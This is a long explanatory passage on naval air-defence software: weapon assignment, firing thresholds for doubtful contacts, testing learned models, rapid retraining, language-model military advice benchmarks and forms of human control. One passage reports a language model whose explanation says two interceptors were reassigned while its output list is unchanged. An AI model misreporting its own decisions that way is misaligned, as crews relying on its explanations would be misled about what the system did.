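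Suppose threat A is worth 10 and threat B is worth 8. Weapon 1 has a kill probability of 0.9 against A and 0.8 against B, while weapon 2 has 0.8 against A but only 0.2 against B. A program that handles threats in order of priority assigns weapon 1 to A and leaves weapon 2 for B, for an expected loss of 10 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4. Swapping the weapons lowers the kill probability slightly against A but raises it greatly against B, which reduces the expected loss to 10 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.6. The program must therefore consider the threats together, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. There are 10 billion ways to assign ten different single-shot weapons to ten threats, and about 10²⁶ ways to assign twenty weapons to twenty threats.

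Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem of assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method for any NP-complete problem that stays fast on every case as the problem grows, and such a method for one would yield fast methods for all of them.

This result applies to the worst large cases, and a single ship's problem may be manageable. Laird (2016), in *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time*, scored each pairing by the threat's priority, the time available and the chance of success, then searched for the plan with the highest total, which is simpler than minimising Manne's formula. Finding the best plan for 13 targets and four weapons took an ordinary laptop about two or three seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) published an exact method that solves large versions of the standard problem in seconds. Approximate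 methods remain useful, though, because a missile that arrives 31 seconds after it crosses the horizon leaves little time for repeated calculations that each take seconds.

Several ships defending one another must also agree on a plan. Suppose two ships, each with one interceptor and a kill probability of 0.7, face the threats valued at 10 and 6. If each independently fires at the higher-valued threat, the expected loss is 10 × 0.09 + 6 = 6.9. If they fire at different threats, it is 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) proposes an algorithm for this problem that is designed to need little communication.

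### Firing in rounds

A ship with enough time can fire, see what survives and fire again, which navies call shoot-look-shoot. In the example with three interceptors, the crew could fire one at each threat and keep the third. There is a 49 per cent chance that both threats are destroyed and the third interceptor stays in its launcher. Otherwise the crew fires it at the survivor, or at A if both survive. The expected loss is

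0.09 × 9 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.21 × 1.8 ≈ 1.82

compared with 2.70 for the best plan that fires all three at once. However, if there is no time for a second round, the crew has fired only one interceptor at each threat and the expected loss is 4.8. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on the time to impact, and a wrong estimate of it can turn the better plan into the worse one. Looking also has to work. A crew that mistakes debris for a surviving missile wastes its last shot.

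*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender that fires a fixed number of interceptors in each round and then learns which threats are left. Solving this problem exactly requires finding the best action for every possible set of surviving threats. With 20 threats, there are about a million such sets, and about 69 billion ways to divide 20 interceptors among the threats. The researchers therefore tested simple rules on smaller cases, where they could calculate the best possible result and compare.

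Chen and colleagues considered three goals: clearing the threats as soon as possible, having the best chance of clearing them all by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats already destroyed. Greedy rules that took account of how hard each threat was to destroy came within about 1 per cent of the optimum if the rule matched the goal. Splitting the shots evenly among the surviving threats was, on average, at most 15 per cent worse than the optimum. An even split needs no estimate of kill probabilities, which is an advantage when those estimates are poor.

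Crews can't reliably check firing plans by rule of thumb, because the best plan sometimes looks like a mistake. In one example, a defender faces three threats and has three shots in each of three rounds. A single shot fails against the threats with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. The plan most likely to destroy all three starts with two shots at the hardest threat, one at the next hardest and none at the easiest, because a single later shot will probably destroy that one. An operator might reasonably think the software had missed a contact. In another example, with four threats and three shots per round, the best plan starts with no shots at the hardest threat.

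The model requires the defender to fire its full number of shots in every round until no threats remain.

### What a mistaken shot costs

Similarly, the standard assignment formula has no term for the harm done if the target is a friendly aircraft or an airliner. Every extra shot with any chance of a kill reduces the expected loss, so the best plan under the formula uses every interceptor that can reach a target.

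Lowering a doubtful contact's value moves it down the queue, but the program will still fire at it if an interceptor is available. Suppose a contact has a 30 per cent chance of being hostile and the loss if a hostile gets through is 10. The software could multiply the two and give the contact a value of 3. One shot with a kill probability of 0.7 then appears to reduce the expected loss from 3 to 0.9.

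Now count the destruction of a friend as a loss of 10 too. If the crew holds fire, the expected loss is still 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. If it fires once, the hostile may survive or the friend may die:

(0.3 × 0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 0.7 × 10) = 0.9 + 4.9 = 5.8

Firing is now almost twice as costly as holding fire. If *h* is the probability that the contact is hostile, *V* the loss from a hostile that gets through and *F* the loss from destroying a friend, firing lowers the expected loss only when

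*h* > *F* / (*F* + *V*)

With both losses at 10, the break-even probability is 0.5. The kill probability cancels out because the calculation ignores the interceptor's cost and assumes that it is equally likely to destroy a friend or an enemy. If destroying a friend counts as four times as bad as a hit on the ship, the break-even probability rises to 0.8. If a hit on the ship counts as nine times as bad as destroying a friend, it falls to 0.1. A crew using 0.1 would fire at the silent contact from the previous section when the IFF equipment was working, since the chance that the contact was hostile was 29 per cent, but not when the equipment was faulty and the chance was 5 per cent.

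*V* also has to account for the chance that a hostile contact would not attack or would miss. If only half of hostile contacts would hit the ship, the expected loss from leaving one alone is 5 instead of 10, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

Even above the break-even threshold, firing immediately may be wrong, because the threshold compares firing now with never firing, and a crew can often wait and learn more. Suppose *h* is 0.6 and both losses are 10. The expected loss is 4.6 from firing now and 6 from never firing. If a short wait would identify the contact with certainty but reduce the kill probability to 0.5, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.0. Extra seconds can therefore reduce the expected loss more than a better interceptor would, although real identification is rarely certain and the chance to fire may pass while the crew waits.

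Deciding how many civilian deaths are as bad as a hit on a warship is a value judgement that no measurement can settle. A captain with under a minute to decide has no time to work it out, so somebody must make it beforehand, whether or not they realise it. By the formula, an officer who writes a doctrine statement that engages any contact with a hostile probability above 0.2 has treated a hit on the ship as four times as bad as the loss of a friend. An engineer who leaves *F* out of the program has set it to zero, unless an identity check or a person stops the shot.

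The people who could set these values include the engineers who choose the defaults, the staff who write doctrine, the captain who adjusts the system, and the government, through the rules of engagement. They may disagree. The crew faces the greatest danger if *V* is set too low, and the passengers of a passing airliner have no say. Outsiders can't easily find out what navies have chosen because, as Roux and van Vuuren note, the inner workings of these systems are usually secret. A navy could at least show its own commanders the firing threshold that a given setting implies, which is easier to judge than a list of weights.

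### The Royal Navy's trial in 2021

The Royal Navy tried two decision aids of this kind at sea in May and June 2021, during a live-fire air and missile defence exercise with ten nations at a range off north-west Scotland (Scott, 2021, *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'*, Janes). The frigate HMS *Lancaster* and the destroyer HMS *Dragon* both carried the software.

STARTLE, made by Roke, gave alerts and recommendations to operators monitoring the air picture, to reduce their workload. SYCOIEA, made by CGI, did threat evaluation and weapon assignment, both for one ship and for a force. The British defence laboratory Dstl wanted to assess the aids' performance and benefits, and to collect live data for improving them. The trial shows that a navy could install such software in the combat information centres of working warships. It is not evidence that crews made better decisions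 with the software, because that would require comparing them with crews who did the same tasks without it.

### Learned rules and language models

Recent research has mostly tried to beat simple assignment rules in simulation. Starý and colleagues scored each pairing of weapon and threat by the probability of interception, the time available and the cost of the interceptor. They offered three sets of weights, called aggressive, balanced and sustainable. Cost has a weight of 0.1 in the aggressive set and 0.4 in the sustainable set. Their baseline was an older rule that takes the closest threat first and assigns the first weapon that can reach it.

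The researchers ran 150 simulated attacks for each set of weights, each with 20 threats against 15 interceptors. With the balanced weights, expected kills rose about 11 per cent, from 5.91 to 6.54. More than 13 of the 20 threats still got through on average, partly because each interceptor could fire only once. Starý and colleagues acknowledge that they used generic data and straight flight paths.

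The gain is also hard to interpret because the total counts a cheap drone and a ballistic missile as one kill each. The score has no term for how much damage a threat would do, and less dangerous threats tend to score higher because the simulation makes dangerous ones harder to hit. The highest scores in the published example were mainly against the first 13 threats, which appear to be the drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle before they strike). The method may have defended better, or it may have shot down more of the easy targets. Weighting each kill by the damage the threat would have done would help to tell which.

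In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a program to choose a target for each of four weapons defending three sites on land against 50 drones. The program used reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions and gradually changed its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. It lost reward whenever a drone hit a site, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the site's value, which Palmas set at 2, 5 or 10. After 80 million training steps, he compared the program with a hand-written rule in 500 simulated attacks. Average damage was 40.7 per cent of the possible maximum with the program and 52.1 per cent with the rule.

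That is a substantial improvement over this particular rule. But the rule ranked drones only by their explosive power and their distance from the sites, weighted by the sites' size and value. The learned program could also see where each weapon was pointing and whether it was ready to fire. It kept weapons locked on to targets for 67 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the rule, so some of its advantage may have come from avoiding slow turns. A hand-written rule that took turning time into account would be a fairer opponent. The simulated drones followed paths fixed in advance and did not react to the defence, and Palmas proposes the program as an adviser to human operators. (A later section takes up why success in a simulator may not carry over to a ship.)

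In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to assign interceptors to targets. The software sent the model distances, closing speeds, threat levels and the previous assignment as a text prompt, and the model returned the new assignment as a list. Each query took one to two seconds. Other code checked the format of each answer and queried the model again if the answer was unusable. After repeated failures, a conventional solver took over.

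The test was one two-dimensional scenario with ten interceptors and ten targets that did not manoeuvre. All ten interceptions succeeded. Autenrieb and Ostermann say conventional methods performed "similar or comparable" on the same scenario, and they leave thorough benchmarking to future work. One of those methods, the Hungarian algorithm, is guaranteed to find the best one-to-one matching for a given table of scores, and ten against ten is a small problem for it. The researchers argue that using a language model avoids having to choose weights for that table. But they prompt the model to favour short distances and protect high-priority sites, so its assignments still involve a trade-off between the two, and nobody can inspect the weights it gives them.

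It is also unclear how much the model contributed, since a program that returned its input assignment unchanged might have done just as well in this scenario. The published algorithm uses the Hungarian method to produce the first assignment, and the model's instructions are to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better.

The researchers present readable explanations as an advantage of the approach. In their sample exchange, which may be only an illustration, the answer describes two interceptors as reassigned, but the list it includes is identical to the previous one. A crew that read only the explanation would wrongly believe that two interceptors had changed targets. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) warns that accuracy alone is not enough to assess such models, because they may make overconfident errors or unsupported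 interpretations.

None of these simulations included a friendly aircraft or an airliner. A program that fired at everything would have lost no points for it.

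## What machine learning changes and how it can be tested

If a programmer wrote a rule to fire at everything, a colleague could spot the mistake by reading it. The same fault is much harder to find in a learned program, because training produces a large set of numbers (weights) instead of readable instructions. Testers have to show the program examples, such as an airliner, and see what it does.

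Anyone who reads the invented engagement rule in the first section can tell without testing it that it would engage a friendly fighter flying low past the ship with a dead transponder, and that it would ignore a missile closing at 190 m/s, just below the rule's 200 m/s threshold. If a learned model made the same decision from ten inputs, each with a hundred possible values, there would be 10²⁰ combinations. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years, so testers can only try a sample and infer how the model would handle the rest.

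Written rules aren't always easier to read than learned models, since several hundred interacting doctrine statements are harder to follow than a model with three weights. Navies also have good reason to accept a less readable model where nobody can write a good rule, for example to tell a small drone from the radar echoes of waves.

### Few battles to learn from

Most classifiers learn from examples labelled with the right answer. In threat evaluation the right answer is often unavailable, because a crew that shoots down an aircraft may never find out whether it was going to attack. *Eval-PPO* (Sun, Zou and Zhang, 2025) names the lack of labels as an obstacle and gets around it by training a program in a tower defence game, where a player tries to stop waves of attackers. The game can provide a score instead of labels only because its designer has already decided what counts as winning.

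Real engagements provide little data for machine learning. In July 2026 the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, wrote that American naval forces had defeated "hundreds of drones, cruise missiles, and ballistic missiles" that year, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). That is a small sample for a classifier, and a lopsided one because all the weapons came from Iran and its proxies. The trade site i-HLS reports that much of what ships and aircraft record stays on board because they lack the bandwidth to send it. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking results. *PoKER* (2026) trains a model to estimate the kill probability of air-to-air missiles and publishes the code, but outsiders cannot fully reproduce its results because the data are classified.

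Developers therefore often train in simulators, where the program learns whatever the reward encourages. The reward that Palmas used has no penalty for shooting at an airliner, and adding one may not be enough. If the penalty is 100 points but an airliner appears in only one simulated attack in 10,000, the penalty lowers the average score by at most 0.01 points per attack. Training may still produce a program that shoots at airliners if doing so slightly improves its score against drones. Developers can add far more airliners to the simulation than a ship would meet, but the program then learns from an unrealistic mix of traffic.

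### When conditions change

A learned model is most reliable on inputs like those it learned from. When the inputs it meets in use differ from its training data, engineers call the mismatch distribution shift. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, the retired naval officer John Babick writes that an engine-room maintenance program trained on peacetime steaming may give dangerously wrong advice in combat, when the crew drives the machinery much harder.

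Identification has the same problem. Suppose a model wrongly labels as hostile one in 10,000 cruising airliners, but 5 per cent of airliners climbing out of a coastal airport, because its training data included few of them (the figures are invented). On the open ocean, where 1 per cent of airliners are climbing, the model would mislabel 0.06 per cent of all airliners. In a narrow strait, where 40 per cent are climbing, the same model would mislabel 2 per cent.

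Written rules also go out of date, but an officer who reads "closing faster than 200 m/s" can ask whether that still suits the local traffic. The learned model has no written rule about climbing airliners that an officer could review in the same way.

### Misplaced confidence

Learned models often attach a percentage to their answers. The percentages are well calibrated if, among the contacts the model rates 90 per cent likely to be hostile, about 90 per cent are hostile.

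A model can be badly calibrated because its training data contained an unrealistic proportion of hostile contacts. Suppose half of the contacts in training were hostile and the model gives a new contact a 90 per cent probability of being hostile, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 2 per cent of contacts at sea are hostile, the odds before considering any evidence about the contact are 1 to 49, rather than the 1 to 1 in training. The same evidence then gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16 per cent. A crew that relied on the model's 90 per cent would fire, even though the corrected probability is well below the firing threshold of 0.8 from the previous section.

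Unfamiliar objects cause a different error. A classifier that has to choose between missile, fighter and airliner divides 100 per cent among those three, whatever the radar has detected. It may give a flock of birds a 97 per cent score for "missile" because birds resemble fighters and airliners even less. The percentage is a comparison of the listed options, not a measure of how familiar the input is. Engineers can add software that flags inputs that look unlike the training data, but it will also miss some.

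Engineers can also correct the percentages by comparing past outputs with what the contacts turned out to be. They need outcomes from similar conditions to do this, which a navy lacks at the start of a new war.

### An enemy who chooses the input

An enemy can create difficult cases on purpose, as warships already do to missiles by launching chaff and decoys. If a model fails on one input in 1,000 and the enemy finds out which, the enemy can present that input every time. A low failure rate in random trials is therefore good evidence of how the system will handle ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform against an enemy who has studied it.

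Navies can ask a separate team to try to fool the model before an enemy does. This finds faults but doesn't produce a failure rate, because another team with more time or better information might succeed where the first failed. The training data also need protection, since someone who can alter them can alter what the model learns. In the Naval War College Review (2026), Chris Demchak treats resilience to cyberattack partly as a staffing problem and offers naval commands a rubric for assigning people to that work.

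### How many clean trials are enough

For ordinary failures, the arithmetic of testing is simple. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

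(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The real rate may be much lower.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% (the shortcut gives 25%) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

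A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1 in 1,000 bound from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Even that bound is not a strict standard, because a ship that identified 200 contacts a day at that failure rate would make a mistake every five days on average.

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose testers try the airliner model on 3,000 airliners over the open ocean, about 30 of which are climbing. The model has a 16 per cent chance of passing without a failure. If it does, the testers would conclude that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That would be true over the ocean, but in the strait the rate would be twenty times that bound. From the 30 climbing airliners, they could conclude only that the failure rate for climbing airliners is below 10 per cent. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten conditions, a navy would need about 3,000 trials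 in each, or 30,000 in total.

The trials must also be independent. Three thousand radar looks at one airliner provide close to the same evidence as a single trial, and a hundred slight variations on each of 30 scenarios may provide little more than 30 trials would. If developers fix a failure and rerun the same trials, a clean result shows only that the fix works on those trials. They need new trials to estimate the failure rate.

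### Simulation, live firing and proof

Only simulation can provide attacks in such numbers. Testers know what every simulated object is, and they can fly an airliner through a missile attack without risking anyone. Engineers can also use simulation to study a whole engagement before building anything. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) divided the time available to counter an incoming threat among the steps of the defence. They simulated human decisions under low stress, machine-assisted decisions under moderate stress and full automation under high stress. Such results depend on the times assumed for each step, and they list human decision times, several simultaneous engagements and better threat models as future work.

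Success in a simulator may not carry over to a ship, because a learned program can rely on the simulator's simplifications. If the simulated drones follow fixed paths, as Palmas's did, the program may lose its advantage when a real drone turns.

Live firing tests the real radar, launcher and crew in real weather, so it can expose problems that nobody thought to simulate. But it is expensive, and a dozen successful firings still leave an upper bound of 22 per cent on the failure rate. Organisers also keep civilian aircraft away from the range, so live firing can't show how often the system would shoot at one. Live firing may be most useful for checking the simulator. If the simulator correctly predicts a dozen varied firings, its other results become more credible.

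A navy can also run the software on a working ship without connecting the software to the launchers, and later compare its labels with flight records. This tests the software on thousands of real airliners but very few attackers.

Formal checks use mathematics to prove that a program obeys a stated rule for every permitted input. Proving this for a large learned model is hard, so engineers may instead put a small hand-written guard between the model and the launcher, with a rule such as "never launch at a track marked friendly, whatever the model recommends". The guard has few enough inputs for a complete proof, but the proof doesn't cover whether the label is correct. If the tracks of a friendly and a hostile aircraft have been swapped, the guard will block a launch at the hostile aircraft. A format check like the one Autenrieb and Ostermann used is weaker still, because it stops malformed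 answers but not badly chosen targets.

### Retraining at sea

Each of these tests applies to one version of a model, and the US Navy wants to change versions often. On 12 February 2026 John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, said the new Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK) turned ships into "learning systems, not static platforms". According to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026), the data would let the navy retrain models "on the fly".

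According to its manufacturer, Applied Intuition (2026), the kit detects, classifies and records what a ship's sensors pick up, but people select the data and retrain the model off the ship. The ship then receives the new version over the air, with "minimal sailor intervention". This is easier to control than a model that changes on board, because somebody can test each version before sending it out.

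The company delivered the first kit in March 2026, and one of its managers called the programme "relatively nascent" in DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026). Applied Intuition says it wants to replace slow manual work in identifying targets, assessing threats and cueing engagements, but these accounts contain no claim that the kit updates the software that fires a crewed warship's weapons.

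After retraining, earlier tests of the radar, the launcher and a written guard remain valid if those parts have not changed. The learned model must be tested again, though testers can reuse the scenarios. They can repeat simulated trials overnight, but repeating a season of live firings takes far longer. The scenarios must also include older threats, since a model that has just learned to recognise a new drone may have become worse at recognising missiles. Whoever selects the training data also has to check the labels, because if the old model's answers serve as labels, the new model will learn the old one's mistakes.

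Some of the evidence from testing an old version can carry over to a new one. Suppose the old version passed 3,000 independent trials, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1 per cent. Engineers then run both versions on 3,000 new cases from the same conditions, and the two agree every time, so the upper bound on how often they disagree is also 0.1 per cent. The new version can fail only where the old one fails or where the two disagree, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.2 per cent. Engineers don't need to know the correct answers to make this comparison, so they can use recordings of contacts that nobody ever identified. But each update adds to the total, which reaches 1.1 per cent after ten. Confidence in the total also falls, because each bound has its own chance of being wrong, so the navy eventually has to test from the beginning.

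The navy's July 2026 strategy favours speed. Its main measure is the time from capturing new data to a military response or adaptation, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy also treats moving too slowly as riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not fully do what people intend. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) says it will "push risk determinations to the lowest level". DefenseScoop reports plans for an AI War Council that would pre-authorise wartime changes to deployment powers.

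The navy has good reason to update models quickly, because enemies change their weapons and a model that nobody updates gets worse through distribution shift. But if it measures only time, a harmful update that arrives quickly counts as a success. The navy could add a second measure, such as the share of updates that pass a fixed set of trials before release. ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook* describes a related tool already in the mine-hunting programme, software that monitors how detection models perform so that the navy can identify and correct malfunctions.

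### Language models in naval command

Language models have spread fastest in staff work. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the US military's platform for such tools, had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025. Phelan said the platform would bring the technology into the navy's daily planning and analysis. On 31 August the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026).

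The US Navy is also putting AI into its Maritime Operations Centers, which command operations above the level of a single ship. According to ExecutiveBiz, a rear admiral said that AI products there already draft courses of action, combine data and exchange information between machines. *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) quotes a vice admiral describing integration as still under way. Neither account makes clear how much of this work uses language models.

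The published examples of machine learning aboard ships are modest. *GenAI at Sea for Naval Surface Forces* (Fox, 2026) describes a pilot project that helps sailors maintain the SPY radar. Cloud services are hard to use at sea because bandwidth is limited and a ship may need to stop transmitting to avoid detection. *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance* (Greenbaum and Freschi) therefore argues for small models that run on board and look up answers in technical manuals. The July strategy goes further and calls for warships to carry language models and AI agents that keep working without communications.

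None of these accounts describes a language model that controls a warship's weapons, but a model used for staff work can still influence who gets killed. The Decoder reported that the US military used Anthropic's Claude for target analysis and strike planning in the war against Iran. A planner may have hours to check such advice, while a crew defending its ship may have seconds.

Evidence about the quality of this advice is thin. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found few benchmarks that systematically assess how models behave in military decisions. The most detailed test here, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. It scored their advice from 0 to 1 for choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly forces, and also checked whether the advice complied with the law of war.

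Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average score of 0.84, and gave legally compliant advice in 92 per cent of cases. Its score fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 per cent of the information, and to 0.52 when they removed 60 per cent. Replacing 40 per cent of the information with conflicting reports lowered the score even more, to 0.48. Models tended to choose one version and ignore the other, and they rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. This matters in a combat information centre, where a conflict between sources may be the first sign of a mistaken identity.

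The three smallest models, which ran on a gaming laptop, scored between 0.17 and 0.22 and complied with the law in 31 to 38.5 per cent of cases. Storing their weights in 4 bits instead of 16 saved memory and time but cut compliance from 31 to 7.5 per cent in one of them, Llama-3.2-3B. Even then, the small models took 17 to 20 seconds on average to answer. Reasoning before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that supported it.

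The exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. Most of the scenarios concern land warfare, and the three language models that did the grading were also among the models tested. Li and colleagues checked potential graders against human experts on 27 scenarios. They report that one grader, Claude, never marked a lawful decision as unlawful, but the published percentages imply that the check included only 13 lawful decisions. By the arithmetic above, 13 trials without an error leave an upper bound of 21 per cent on the error rate. The results also date from early 2026, and newer models have come out since. Still, a navy considering such a tool should test it with missing and contradictory reports, because testing only with complete information would have missed the largest drops in score.

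### What a destroyer should demand

In a July 2026 essay for the Center for International Maritime Security, Babick writes from the viewpoint of an executive officer, a ship's second in command. He asks for AI that runs entirely on board, shows its sources and uncertainty, stays within set limits and makes its failures obvious to the crew. He would use it mainly for maintenance, log summaries, training and finding approved emergency procedures. He wants the procedures tool to draw only on verified documents and never invent guidance. Babick works for EdgeRunner, a company with an interest in AI that runs without a network, but ships do lose communications, so the case for offline operation doesn't depend on who employs him.

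Some of his demands are easier to test than others. A crew can disconnect the network to see whether the tool still works, and can easily trace an answer to a page in a manual. How well the tool works offline depends partly on the hardware. The smallest models did badly in Li and colleagues' tests, but the larger open models, which a navy could in principle run on its own servers, did much better. A readable explanation is weaker evidence, because the model may write one that does not match its answer, as in Autenrieb and Ostermann's sample exchange.

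"Fails loudly" is the hardest demand to meet because a confident wrong answer looks the same as a confident right one, whereas a disconnected server is easy to notice. Babick acknowledges that such models can fail silently and relies on trained, sceptical sailors to catch the errors (a later section examines how well people do this). He sets no acceptable error rate, so an executive officer can't use his list alone to decide when to reject a product.

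He also worries that sailors will lose the ability to work without the tool, for example in a combat information centre that depends on AI to match radar detections to tracks. He wants the executive officer to ask what manual process remains if the system fails, whether the crew has trained without it, and whether the crew still knows how to do the work itself. A crew can test this by running the same exercise with the software on and off and comparing the times and errors.

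## What human control means aboard a warship

A crew that can fight without software may not have time to do so in a real attack, so it has to decide beforehand how much of the firing to leave to the system. People usually describe the options in terms of a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in a shot. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the system can select targets and fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects targets and fires with no person able to intervene in time. The same warship can operate in all three ways within a few hours.

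### Three settings on one ship

A warship's weapons system has a human in the loop when a person, such as the tactical action officer, must approve every shot. The screen shows a track labelled hostile and a recommended interceptor, and nothing launches until the officer presses a key. The term applies whether the officer spends a minute checking the flight path or presses the key at once because the label is red.

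If the crew switches to automatic fire with a veto, the system might announce that it will engage the track in four seconds unless somebody stops it. This arrangement is called human on the loop, or command by negation, as described in the first section. Compared with requiring approval, a veto makes a slow crew less likely to lose the ship but more likely to shoot down an airliner.

The value of the veto depends on how much warning the operator gets. If the system fires one second after a track first meets its criteria, the operator has one second to veto, unless somebody had already noticed the track and realised it was about to qualify. Stopping the engagement after launch helps only if the crew can still destroy or divert the interceptor.

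A close-in gun left in automatic mode, such as Phalanx, is harder to classify. It fires by itself but a person can override it, so whether the human is on the loop or out of it depends on whether someone is watching the console and has time to intervene. A hypothetical gun might fire at anything approaching within 2 km at more than 150 m/s. A missile at 900 m/s covers that distance in 2.2 seconds, before a sailor can understand what is happening, so the human is out of the loop. With the same gun on the same setting, an aircraft that has been approaching for five minutes at 160 m/s gives the sailor plenty of time to switch the gun off, so the human is on the loop.

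Some naval weapons are designed to fire without a person approving each shot. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one, without further human involvement. The mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were, so Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, considers the risk of hitting the wrong target to have been extremely low. Before laying the mine, people had limited what it could attack.

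### Aegis settings and doctrine statements

Aegis crews set similar limits with if-then doctrine statements, which Montgomery describes in *Trust in the Machine* (2019). Before a deployment, the crew finds out what threats are likely in the region and writes both general and threat-specific statements. A statement can refer to a track's position, height, course, speed, identity and IFF response, how close it will pass, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. When a track fits a statement, the system can go as far as choosing and launching a weapon. The crew should revise the statements when the ship moves to another region.

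Published accounts describe two main ways to run Aegis. One, described by Work, is an automatic mode for raids that would overwhelm human operators. The system selects and engages targets under supervision, and the crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, writes that the navy normally puts a deliberate human break before firing. This break puts the human in the loop, rather than on the loop as in the automatic mode. The crew builds it into the doctrine statements, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can also disable the missile launchers.

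The key determines whether missiles can leave the ship, but it does not select a target. If a crew turned the key to permit one launch while an automatic statement was active, the ship might also fire at any other track that matched the statement. To approve each engagement separately, the crew also needs statements that only recommend engagements.

An invented example raises the question of whether a person controlled a shot. A statement reads, "Between 18:00 and 20:00, in a marked area north-west of the ship, engage any air track below 100 m that is closing faster than 250 m/s and gives no friendly IFF reply." At 18:40 a track meets these conditions, and an interceptor launches.

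One answer is that people controlled the engagement in advance, just as a captain who gives standing orders to a junior officer controls what happens while the captain is asleep. They chose the kind of track, the place and the hours the statement would cover, and they had an afternoon to think instead of ten seconds. They could test the statement against last week's recorded traffic to see which aircraft it would have engaged, and the captain could ask a lawyer about it. At 18:40 the software carried out their decision, with less risk of panic or confusion.

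The opposite answer is that nobody controlled the launch when it happened, because the crew had approved a description of a target and no person judged this contact. A junior officer with standing orders can notice that something is wrong and wake the captain, but the software can react only to facts that its rules and inputs cover. A distress call on a civilian radio frequency would therefore not stop the launch.

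The crew may not have understood what it was authorising. Montgomery interviewed combat systems operators and found that they distrusted Aegis partly because they did not understand how its doctrine statements interact. For example, one statement might label any aircraft that leaves an air corridor "assumed hostile", and another might have Aegis engage assumed hostile aircraft within 10 km. Each could be reasonable by itself, but together they would make Aegis fire at an airliner that left the corridor to avoid a thunderstorm and came within 10 km of the ship.

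Both answers are right, but they concern different decisions. The crew controlled the policy, not its application to this track. The value of controlling the policy depends on how well the crew could foresee which tracks would fit it. That is easier when nearly everything in the area is a weapon, and much harder in a strait with an airway above it. Sari (2026) observes that militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, where civilians are mostly absent.

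Limits on time and place also matter a great deal. Suppose one airliner in 10,000 fits a statement, and 50 airliners pass each day. If the statement stays active for 30 days, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one airliner fits it (1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰). If it is active for only two hours, about four airliners pass and the chance is 0.04 per cent. The same statement therefore gives much weaker control if nobody sets an end time, or if the next watch doesn't know it is active.

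### The American definitions

The United States classifies weapons by who selects the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, has three relevant definitions:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
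- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon malfunctions.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the usual international one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds variations of it in the work of the International Committee of the Red Cross and of critics of such weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the new directive dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

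The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. Choosing from a ranked list meets this condition even if the software left the most important contact off the list.

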